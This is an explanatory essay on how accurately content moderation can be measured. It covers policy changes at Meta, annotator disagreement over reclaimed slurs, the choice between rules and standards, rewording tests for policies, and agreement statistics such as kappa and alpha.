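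| Subject | Before 7 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Banned references to women as "household objects or property or objects in general" | Wording deleted |
| Transgender and non-binary people | Banned references to them as "it" | Wording deleted |
| Mental illness | No permission to call people mentally ill over gender or sexual orientation | "We do allow allegations of mental illness or abnormality" on those grounds |
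| Jobs | No express permission | Allows arguments for "gender-based limitations of military, law enforcement, and teaching jobs" |
| Reason for the rules | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" | Sentence deleted |

The deletions are harder to interpret than the permissions. A reviewer could still remove a post calling women property under some more general ban on dehumanising speech, and some prohibitions, such as the one on Holocaust denial, stayed in place. The sentence about mental illness is clearer. A December 2024 post saying that gay people are mentally ill broke Meta's rules on 6 January and was allowed on 8 January, although neither its wording nor its meaning had changed.

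Suppose Meta had a test set of 1,000 posts, 30 of them of this kind, and a classifier that matched every label. When the policy changed, the classifier's accuracy would have dropped overnight from 100% to 97%, although neither the classifier nor the posts had changed. The correct label therefore depends on what Meta decides, but it was clear on both days to a careful reader of the policy. Meta would recover the lost accuracy by retraining the classifier.

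The new text did introduce an ambiguity. Meta allows these allegations "given political and religious discourse" about the subject. That phrase could give Meta's reason for allowing them, or it could set a condition under which a taunt aimed at a gay classmate is still forbidden. Meta could remove this ordinary ambiguity by redrafting the sentence.

Some advocacy groups did not accept Meta's decision in 2025 to change what its reviewers would label hateful. The digital rights group EFF said the revised policy allowed dehumanising statements about vulnerable groups. GLAAD, which campaigns for LGBTQ people, called the newly permitted posts anti-LGBTQ speech and complained that Meta had also dropped a ban on users declaring themselves homophobic, Islamophobic or racist. Someone who says that Meta's moderation became less accurate in 2025 may be judging it by the old rules, or by a definition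 that Meta never held. The number of posts removed can't show whether accuracy fell, because in the month of the policy change Meta also began to rely less on its own searches for hateful posts and more on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

A post's label can also change even if the rule's wording stays the same. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of a British local politician. Meta had decided to leave the video on Facebook, but the Board found that it contained hate speech against refugees and overturned the decision. Anyone who had scored Meta on that video would then have had to change its label.

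### Categories that change people

Social categories can shift even when no one rewrites the policy. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes one way this happens. When experts classify people, those people learn of the classification and respond to it, so the category no longer fits them in quite the same way. Hacking calls this the looping effect, and he calls the people it changes "moving targets".

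Ian Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. Patients learned what doctors expected while doctors learned from them, and within a decade the average number of personalities was 17. People can also gain some control over a category applied to them. Doctors and courts spent decades defining homosexuality as a disease and a crime, until gay pride gave gay people some control over how others classified them.

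Once members of a group reclaim a slur, a rule that treats the word as a mark of hatred begins to flag posts by the people it was meant to protect. Public attitudes to slurs also change. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, note that entertainers casually used the anti-gay f-word in the early 2000s and that the public turned against this in the mid-2010s. Moderation also changes what people write, because users replace letters with asterisks or invent substitute words to get past filters.

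Looping alone does not put an upper limit on accuracy either. In the same London Review of Books essay, Hacking discusses obesity, which the World Health Organisation defined in 1998 as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 30. Fat people have formed organisations to restore their dignity, but their campaigns do not affect what people weigh. No such measurement can show whether a use of a reclaimed slur is hateful, but the judgment of the people who reclaimed the word might take its place. If they agreed on when its use is hateful, a platform could adopt their view and train reviewers to follow it.

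### Do community members agree about reclaimed slurs?

Chance and colleagues tested this with participants recruited through groups for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI. Of the 21 people who finished the task, six labelled posts containing the f-word, nine the b-word and six the n-word. Each participant belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word in the posts they labelled. The researchers gave them no training.

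The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate speech datasets and, for each slur, selected 100 texts that an automated tool had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. For each text, the annotators said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, how it was used and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

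The agreement scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, the same scale as the moderators' 0.46. A negative score means agreement was worse than chance, and researchers usually consider 0.80 high. The percentages are calculated from the study's label counts, excluding blank answers. The last two rows show how far Perspective API, a widely used automated tool, differed from the annotators. They give the average gap between its estimate of how likely a text is to attack an identity group and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported.

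| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement: what kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement: report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement: report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Answers in favour of reporting a member | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Answers in favour of reporting an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
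| Perspective's average gap, author a member | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Perspective's average gap, author an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Annotators were more than twice as likely to want a text containing the n-word reported if they imagined an outsider had written it. But knowing who wrote a text would not have made them agree, because agreement scores stayed low even when they all imagined the same kind of author.

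Annotators can agree on many texts even when alpha is low. When they imagined that a text containing the n-word was written by a member of the group, the figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 70% of the time, largely because both usually said no. When they imagined an outsider had written it, they agreed a little less than half the time, which is no better than tossing coins. This is surprising because both people the researchers interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it.

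Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator thought a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Some of the b-word texts were about actual dogs, and some of the f-word texts were about cigarettes. No amount of context would have resolved other differences. A trans interviewee saw the f-word as one that gay men had reclaimed and did not consider it theirs to use. Another, who had grown up with slurs in a different language, thought harm depended on the intention behind a word, which could be "any word really".

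These results are weaker evidence about how people sort content than about their values, because the researchers asked people what they would want a system to report and did not give them a policy to apply. Willner would expect people to disagree about what they want, and a written rule might have brought their answers closer together. Panels of six to nine people from AI research groups also can't show how divided Black people, queer people or women are in general, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that they can. The study does undermine the hope that a platform can settle these cases by hiring a few members of the community, since another few might well have given different answers.

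Perspective mostly scored the texts as if outsiders had written them. It never scored a text containing the n-word below 0.40, so its scores were close to the annotators' when they imagined an outsider as the author and far from them when they imagined a Black author. It also gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once. The comparison is a little unfair because Perspective estimates whether a text is an identity attack, not whether anyone would want it reported. It also received only the text, so it could not tell members from outsiders. The study did not test a language model given a policy.

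Perspective's error also depended on how the researchers combined the annotators' answers. For n-word texts by an imagined Black author, its distance from the human verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 when a majority of annotators had to want the text reported and 0.27 when one was enough. A platform might choose the one-annotator rule to protect anyone who feels attacked, or the majority rule to protect Black users' own speech.

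## Writing a rule exact enough to apply

If loosely worded rules cause disagreement, a platform could try writing rules that leave nothing to interpret. For example, the annotators who disagreed about reclaimed slurs would have agreed almost completely under a policy of reporting every post that contains the n-word. But they would also have had to report many posts that they wanted to protect, a drawback that exact rules usually have.

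### Rules and standards

Lawyers face the same choice when they draft a law. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, and "do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards by deciding what counted as safe.

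According to Kaplow, rules usually take more work to write than standards, but standards take more work each time somebody has to interpret one. Which takes less work overall therefore depends on how often people will apply it. Suppose an exact policy takes 500 hours to write and a loose one takes 5, but each decision takes half a minute under the exact policy and two minutes under the loose one. The exact policy makes up for its extra writing time after 19,800 decisions. Twenty reviewers working at the pace Willner describes, a thousand decisions a day each, would make that many in a day.

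Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A list of forbidden statements helps honest users stay within a platform's policy, but it also helps a stalker write a frightening message that contains none of them.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. "Remove all nudity" is a very short rule. A standard can run to several pages and list ten factors to weigh but still leave the decision to the reviewer, so a long policy is not necessarily exact.

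Exact rules also produce some bad results, but the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) for applying them strictly. Judith Wagner DeCew, who reviewed the book, explains that Schauer saw a rule as resting on a generalisation, such as that driving above 55 miles an hour is dangerous. This generalisation is over-inclusive because it covers some drivers who are safe at that speed on an empty road. A ban on drinking under the age of 21 is under-inclusive because it doesn't cover some older people who can't drink responsibly. It is also over-inclusive if some 19-year-olds can.

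Schauer did not consider such rules defective. A bad result may be a reason to revise the rule, but until someone does, the rule still decides the case. If reviewers could set a rule aside whenever its result looked wrong, they would be deciding each case by the rule's purpose, and would disagree about that purpose as they did before. Schauer also saw rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers. An exact policy moves the decision from the reviewer to the person who wrote the policy, which a platform with thousands of contractors may want.

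### The same 100 posts under two drafts

A platform wants to remove threats of violence, so that its users do not have to fear for their physical safety. Its first draft is a standard: "Remove threats of violence." Its second is a list. Reviewers must remove a post if it meets all three of these criteria, and must leave it up otherwise:

1. The post names, tags or addresses a particular person.
2. The writer states that he or she will do something to that person.
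3. The act would kill or physically injure the person.

Reviewers using the list must also ignore tone, motive and whether the two people know each other. Two reviewers then independently label the same 100 reported posts under each draft. The posts and results are invented, so we can specify what the writer of each post meant and therefore which posts should be removed. In the table, "split" means the reviewers chose different labels, and "both wrong" means they agreed on a label that defeats the purpose of the policy.

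| Type of post | Number | Should it go? | Standard: split | Standard: both wrong | List: split | List: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless ("The parking on Elm Street is a disgrace") | 45 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open threat ("Dan Price, I will break your legs on Friday") | 20 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke between friends ("Priya, I will kill you if you spoil the ending") | 15 | No | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
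| Veiled threat ("Helen, I know which bus your daughter takes") | 12 | Yes | 7 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Threat of rough handling ("Marcus, I will push you off that stage") | 8 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 yes, 60 no | 16 | 3 | 2 | 27 |

The list cuts the number of disagreements from 16 to 2. The remaining two are about whether a fall from a low stage would injure anyone, so even this list contains a vague word. But the reviewers now agree to remove every joke and leave up every veiled threat. Under the standard, they made these mistakes only occasionally because they could use their judgment.

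Each reviewer gave 100 verdicts, so there are 200 under each draft. Whenever the reviewers split, one of the two verdicts defeats the purpose. In total, 22 verdicts defeat the purpose under the standard (16 from splits and 6 from the three posts that both reviewers got wrong) and 56 under the list (2 from splits and 54 from the other 27 posts). Measured against the purpose, the reviewers were 89% accurate under the standard and 72% accurate under the list. Measured against the list's wording, they were 99% accurate, since the only errors are one verdict in each of the two splits.

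A platform that publishes the 99% figure is accurately reporting how well its reviewers apply the policy. The errors have moved from application, where a reviewer misapplies the policy, to fit, where a reviewer applies it correctly but gets a result its writers did not want. Priya's friend loses his post either way, and an appeal will not help him, because the removal was correct under the list.

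Better drafting can close part of the gap between the rule and its purpose. The platform might exempt posts between people who follow each other, and add a ban on mentioning where a person's relatives live or travel. Suppose the exemption protects 11 of the 15 jokes, but also 3 open threats from former partners who never unfollowed their targets. The ban catches 8 of the 12 veiled threats, along with 2 harmless posts from neighbours who had seen somebody's daughter on the bus. The reviewers would now agree on the wrong answer for 13 posts instead of 27. If they still split on the same two posts, they would be 86% accurate when judged by the rule's purpose, which is nearly as accurate as under the standard and far more consistent.

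A platform can therefore improve the trade-off between consistency and fit by revising its first list, and it gives up more than it needs to if it doesn't. Each improvement has drawbacks, though, because reviewers need to see who follows whom and the policy gets longer. People may also disagree about the policy's purpose, since some would say that a joke about killing has no place on the site even between friends. An exact list keeps that disagreement from affecting the score but doesn't resolve it.

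### Do definitions make people agree?

In the example, the list made the reviewers agree because the numbers were chosen to produce that result. Experiments with real annotators have had mixed results, and most of the difference seems to come from the kind of definition the annotators received.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, ran the experiment with Twitter's definition that Sang and Stanton cite. They showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. A randomly chosen 25 of them saw the definition above every tweet. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions and was not consistently higher among people who had the definition.

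Those who read the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets on average, compared with 18% for the others. They also nearly always gave the same answer about banning a tweet as about whether it was hate speech. But Twitter's definition banned attacks on people because of their ethnicity or religion without specifying what counts as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example of a claim that refugees "will live off our money", a sweeping generalisation that may or may not be hate speech. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

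A later experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, compared a short definition of hate speech with a detailed one. They took 200 Twitter posts that had each split an earlier panel of three annotators two to one, and randomly assigned 60 new annotators to three groups of 20. The first group gave their own opinions on whether each post was hateful. The second received a short definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group. The third received detailed guidelines and was told to disregard personal feelings.

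| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, probably because it replaced one vague word, "hateful", with another, "abusive". The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even though people had previously disagreed about every post in the test. This is the best evidence that exact rules can work. It also suggests that the low agreement reported in many studies of hate speech comes more from the lack of a usable rule than from any limit set by language.

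Two annotators with the detailed guidelines still gave different labels in about one of every 16 comparisons. Röttger and colleagues think some disagreement is unavoidable, because annotators fall back on their own judgment where the guidelines have gaps. The experiment also didn't test whether the guidelines matched what people find hateful. The annotators agreed on what the guidelines classed as hate speech, and they had been told to ignore whether they found it hateful themselves. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner described setting aside one's own view in this way as putting on another morality. He thought it was central to a moderator's job and part of what makes the job draining.

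The newest controlled test helps to explain these results, although it concerns media bias rather than moderation. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, each participant received one of six definitions, which covered three concepts in a short and a long version. For bias in language, the three concepts were loaded words, grammar that hides who did something, and demeaning labels.

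Ratings changed when the definition described a different concept, but making the definition longer had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 6, articles averaged 3.77 for bias in language when the definition was about loaded words and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Agreement was only slightly higher with long definitions (an alpha of 0.40) than with short ones (0.35). For three of the four kinds of bias, the ratings changed most for articles near the middle of the scale, where a platform would most want help.

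Wessel and colleagues deliberately left edge cases and counterexamples out of their long definitions, which only explained the same idea at greater length. Guidelines of the kind Röttger and colleagues recommend explain, with examples, how to choose between classes. Guidelines probably raise agreement by deciding doubtful cases in advance, while further explanation of a general idea probably does little to raise it. This fits Kaplow's distinction between a rule and a merely detailed law.

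Even detailed criteria differ in how exact they are. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, five annotators with a background in language research applied three written criteria to 200 texts, a sample weighted towards hard cases. Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether a text contained usable instructions for causing harm, 71% on whether its author had a harmful intention, and 70% on whether its wording was harmful on the surface.

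The last figure is surprising, since every annotator could see the wording. But under that criterion, toxic words that were mild, joking or incidental didn't count unless they were "repeated, severe, or dominant", and annotators had to judge each of those qualities. Numbered steps for making a weapon are easier to recognise. The annotators could also answer "uncertain", which probably lowered all three figures.

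Legal training and legal definitions may help people agree on what counts as hate speech. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law student volunteers judged online posts against legal definitions and reached an alpha of 0.623 in their first round. That is more than double the best figure in Ross and colleagues' experiment, but the posts and the people also differed, so the definitions may not explain the higher agreement.

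Majumdar and colleagues finalised their guidelines before two annotators labelled the Bluesky posts, but the annotators still disagreed on 31 posts in the random sample. They resolved 21 of these through discussion, refining the guidelines as they went, and left 10 to a third annotator. About two-thirds of the disagreements therefore came from slips or gaps that discussion could fix. On the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the annotators disagreed 163 times, mostly about whether something was rude, intolerant or threatening.

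Filling every gap makes a policy longer. A set of guidelines for Facebook moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages, according to Röttger and colleagues. That is about fifty times the length Willner thinks human reviewers can use. Reviewers forget what a policy that long says, so they again make some of the errors that its exact wording had prevented.

### Testing a policy by rewording it

Willner, who thinks language limits accuracy, has also helped develop a method for writing policies that leave readers as little room for interpretation as possible. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, needed such policies to train a small language model of the same name to label posts under whatever policy it receives. They gave the model the same posts under contradictory policies, so a post might violate a strict hate speech policy and comply with a lenient one. The model could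 then get the labels right only by following the text of each policy. If the policies had been vague, it could have guessed many of the labels from a general sense of what seems offensive.

Their method for removing vagueness has six steps.

1. The team writes a policy by hand. It defines the harm, lists what violates the policy and what is exempt, and gives borderline examples.
2. A language model rewrites the policy, changing as much of the wording as it can while keeping the meaning, and the team corrects any odd phrasing.
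3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels a batch of posts under the reworded policy and then labels the same posts under the original.
4. The team sets aside every post that received the same label twice. For each mismatch, they decide which label follows the original policy more faithfully.
5. They revise the original to remove the cause of the mismatches, with help from the reasons that SafetyKit gave for its labels.
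6. They have the new draft reworded and repeat the process until the F1 score between the two versions is above 0.9.

If the original bans "attacks" on religious groups and the rewording bans "hostile remarks" about them, a post calling a group's beliefs silly might be allowed under the original but not under the rewording. The team would then know that the policy has to state whether ridicule of beliefs counts. Policy writers used to have no quick way to find this out. In his Harvard talk, Willner compared their work to astrology because they had to guess how moderators would react to a phrase, then wait for retraining to find out if they were right.

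Here F1 compares two sets of labels with each other, not with a ground truth. If each version flags 100 posts and 91 of them are the same, F1 is 0.91 and the policy passes, even though 18 posts still get different labels. The team corrected such differences by hand. Chakrabarti and colleagues say a policy is exact enough when human raters would reach 0.9 on it, but their stopping test compares one tool's labels under two wordings. People with different backgrounds may disagree about a policy even when the tool labels posts consistently under both wordings.

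Facebook's early nudity policy shows what this test can miss. Outsourced reviewers in India removed photographs of kissing and holding hands under a ban on anything else "sexually explicit". Willner concluded that Facebook and the reviewers understood those words differently and that a policy writer cannot assume shared values. If Facebook had reworded the clause as "openly sexual", the same reviewers would probably have removed the same photographs. The F1 between the two sets of labels would then have been close to 1, and the team would have set the kissing photographs aside as settled.

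The method does not test fit, so the list that removed Priya's friend's joke might well pass. Chakrabarti and colleagues say openly that for training it does not matter whether a policy's answers are wise or practical.

They tested the finished model on English-language posts and policy versions that were not in its training data. The table gives its scores beside the F1 of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since outperformed. Ethos is a hate speech dataset made by other researchers.

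| Category | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech (incivility to others in a conversation) | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

The model also covers violent threats and drug sales, but the paper gives no separate scores for them. Chakrabarti and Willner, the lead authors, work for Zentropi, a company that sells this kind of labelling system, so they have an interest in good results. They have released the model, so anyone can check its performance.

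An F1 of 91% on hate speech is impressive for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, but the team chose policies that suit the method. They left out any criterion that depends on the author's intentions, on whether a claim is true, or on any other information from outside the text. They also acknowledge that "highly subjective categories" may never reach the 0.9 threshold. A moderator has to know the intention to tell Priya's friend from someone who means to hurt her, and has to judge what is true to enforce a policy against medical hoaxes. The scores come from the part of moderation where exact wording works best, and a platform should expect lower scores on the rest.

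Harassment had the lowest score even within this selection. Nearly a third of the posts the model flagged as harassment were permitted under the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the category caused the low score. One plausible reason is that harassment often depends on how many times someone has written and whether the other person has asked them to stop, and a single post may show neither.

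A platform could test fit by changing the method's fourth step. Besides the mismatches, the policy writers would read a random sample of the posts on which the two versions agreed, and mark every label they would be unwilling to defend to the user concerned. At Facebook, a sample of a few dozen removed photographs would probably have included one of a couple holding hands.

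## Measuring how far competent people agree

To find out whether people apply a policy the same way, a platform has to give several of them the same posts and compare their labels, since rewording the policy only tests whether one tool applies two drafts the same way. The overall agreement rate can mislead, because two reviewers can agree on 92% of posts and still hardly agree about which ones break the rules.

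### Running the test

The platform starts by drawing posts at random. A standard formula for the sample size is z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where e is the margin of error, p is the share the platform wants to estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A margin of five percentage points requires 384 posts when p is set to 0.5, the value that gives the largest sample. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to sample 382 Reddit posts from communities devoted to arguing about AI and 384 from general AI communities.

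A sample of that size can contain very few violations. Their automated detector classed 4.4% of posts in the general communities as toxic, so 384 of those posts would include only about 17 toxic ones, too few to show much about how people disagree over toxicity. A platform whose violations are rare needs a bigger sample, or a second sample drawn from posts that users have reported. It should score the reported posts separately, since contested posts are probably more common among them.

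Several reviewers then label every post without consulting each other. Zhang and colleagues used three researchers with at least three years' experience of studying online toxicity. They worked from the same written definitions, which included rules for borderline cases (criticism of an AI company was not toxic unless it became rude or insulting), and met only after labelling all 766 posts. A platform should likewise keep the labels made before any discussion, because most posts are reviewed by one person working alone, and labels revised after discussion reflect what a group can agree on together. It should also use its ordinary reviewers at their ordinary pace, since researchers with plenty of time will probably agree more than hurried staff.

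Some posts should go back to the same reviewer later, mixed in with new ones, to show how often reviewers contradict themselves. Few researchers check this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. When they repeated texts themselves, they waited two weeks so that people would be less likely to answer from memory.

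### Correcting for luck

Raw agreement is the share of posts that two reviewers label the same way. If two reviewers label 1,000 posts, each flags 50, and they agree on 920, their raw agreement is 92%.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the agreement comes from posts that neither reviewer flagged. Of the 90 posts that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 10.

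Two people who each flagged 5% of posts at random, without reading any, would agree almost as often. They would both flag 0.25% of posts (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), which makes 90.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers get beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.920 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the reviewers had each flagged half the posts and still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

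Cohen's kappa compares two people. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, tolerates missing labels and can treat a near miss on a scale as less serious than a wide one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For simple labels, observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same post that differ, with more weight on posts that received more labels. If three reviewers split two to one on a post, two of its three pairs differ. Expected disagreement is the share of pairs that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the posts. In the example, observed disagreement is 8% and expected disagreement is 9.5%, so alpha is also about 0.16. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for panels of a fixed size.

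*Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a widely used scale that labels kappa values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions, and a low kappa does not prove that the reviewers are bad. Suppose two reviewers each independently judge 96% of posts correctly. If half the posts violate the policy, their kappa will be about 0.85. If only 1% do, it will be about 0.18, although the reviewers are just as skilled. The lower value is still justified, because the policy permits about four-fifths of the posts that each reviewer flags in the second case.

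Comparing kappas across categories is risky because kappa depends partly on how common each category is in the sample. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators of posts in several languages reached an average kappa of 0.71 on whether a post was adult content and only 0.25 on whether it was a scam. People may find scams hard to recognise, or the sample may have contained few of them. A platform should publish the full table of labels along with kappa, so that readers can tell which explanation applies.

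Dutta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking the same annotators several questions about the same 50 comments. Six of the annotators had at least five years' experience of labelling subjective material, and four had one year. The table gives their alphas beside those for a large crowdsourced dataset from 2017, the source of most of the 50 comments.

| Question | Crowd, 2017 | Five or more years' experience | One year's experience |
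|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Insult | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Identity attack | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Threat | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Profanity | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Of these five questions, toxicity produced the least agreement in both experienced groups. The instructions defined it partly by whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a discussion. When a separate question asked whether the comment would make the annotators themselves want to leave, the alphas were only 0.28 for the most experienced group and 0.20 for the other. Both groups agreed most about profanity, presumably because swear words are easy to spot. On all five questions in the table, the most experienced people agreed less than those with one year's experience, but the groups were so small that this could be chance. The researchers chose the comments according to how much earlier annotators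 had disagreed about them, so these figures don't show how often people agree on ordinary posts.

### Twelve people who agreed 40% of the time

Willner's most striking evidence of disagreement comes from Facebook's work on child sexual abuse material. In the talk that Iyer published, he recalled asking 12 full-time employees to decide separately which items to report to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Although they had been filing these reports for a year, they "could only agree about 40% of the time". Willner added that most other areas of moderation are worse. He was speaking from memory and cited no written study, so readers cannot check how the items were chosen or what counted as agreement.

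Willner probably meant that all 12 people gave the same answer on about 40% of the items. The average agreement between pairs can't have been 40%, because when 12 people choose between two labels, at least 30 of the 66 possible pairs (45%) agree, even if the group splits six against six.

If so, the employees may have been more accurate than their 40% agreement rate makes them seem. Suppose every item had a right answer and each person occasionally missed it, independently of the others. If each person were right about 93% of the time, all 12 would agree on about 40% of items, because 0.93 to the 12th power is roughly 0.4. Any two of them would agree on 86% of items, and a vote among all 12 would almost never be wrong. Willner's summary of the result, "no consensus", would be far too strong for such a group.

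The figure also fits a much worse situation, in which the employees agreed completely on 40% of the items and split evenly on the rest. Counting the dissenters on each item would distinguish the two situations. If independent slips were the cause, about 95% of the items would have at most two dissenters, and about one in 10,000 would split evenly. Real errors are not independent, because some items are harder for everybody, so the truth was probably somewhere in between. Some of the hard items may have depended on a fact that nobody could see, such as whether the person in a photograph was 17 or 19.

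### A slip or a difference of judgment

A slip is a label that a reviewer would take back if she noticed what she had missed. A difference of judgment is a disagreement that remains after both reviewers have looked at the post again. Showing reviewers some posts more than once helps to estimate how common each is.

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 American crowd workers label the same texts twice, choosing texts that had divided earlier annotators. When asked whether a text was offensive, two different workers disagreed 31.7% of the time, and the same worker changed their answer 25.6% of the time. If a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, 25.6% is how often reviewers would disagree even if they all held the same views. The other six points, about a fifth of the total disagreement, would then come from lasting differences between people. That share may be even smaller, because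 workers who remembered their first answers would have seemed more consistent than they were.

The texts were difficult and the workers were untrained, so trained reviewers with a clear policy should be more consistent. But many of the workers contradicted their own earlier judgments, which suggests that not every disagreement is a clash of values.

Even a conscientious reviewer can be inconsistent when a case is borderline. The reviewer may decide one week that a mild joke about a haircut is degrading and decide two weeks later that it isn't. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would separate ambiguous texts, on which people waver, from subjective ones, on which each person is steady but people differ. They had two researchers sort the texts into these kinds by reading them. The researchers barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.26 for the texts about offensiveness),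 and their sorting did not match the patterns in the labels.

Repeat labelling therefore shows how much people waver but not why, and finding the cause usually means asking them. For *Hatemoji* (2021), a set of tests for hate expressed through emoji, three trained annotators labelled 3,930 invented posts. The 289 posts that had caused a disagreement or that someone had found unrealistic were then reviewed, and the annotators were interviewed one by one. Of these posts, 119 were judged ambiguous or unrealistic and were replaced, which suggests that the annotators had made mistakes on many of the others.

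A platform can do something similar by taking reviewers back through each disputed post in stages.

| What the platform does | What happens | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the post and the rule again | A reviewer points to something she missed and changes her label | Slip |
| Shows the post and the rule again | A reviewer says it could go either way | Borderline case |
| Adds the thread or the account's history | The labels converge | Missing context |
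| Asks how each reviewer understood the rule | They read the same clause differently | Gap in the policy |
| Asks each to explain the other's label | Both understand it and keep their own | Difference of judgment |

Reviewers should see their colleagues' labels only at the last stage. A reviewer who learns earlier that she was outvoted may give up a label she could have defended, and the platform would then wrongly record that label as a mistake.

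*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reducible disagreement, which shrinks when people get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which doesn't. The stages follow this distinction. The platform can remove the reducible part by spending more, and policy writers can settle gaps in the wording by choosing one reading. The remaining disagreement matters most for calculating the best score any system could reach.

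### What disputed labels reveal

Most published datasets come without interviews, so researchers must infer the cause of a dispute from the labels. HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 posts, provides a little more evidence. Three crowd workers labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training set.

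How much such disagreement matters depends on the policy. In a separate test set, 950 posts were in dispute, and on 405 of them every worker chose either hateful or offensive. Those 405 disputes would not affect a platform that removed both kinds of post, but a platform that removed only hateful posts would have to settle each one.

Muhumuza and colleagues used the highlighted words to test whether people had misread these boundary posts or had set different thresholds for hatred. For each pair of people, they divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Among pairs of workers who chose different labels, 73.1% overlapped substantially, with a score of at least 0.3, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people mostly saw the same evidence but set different thresholds.

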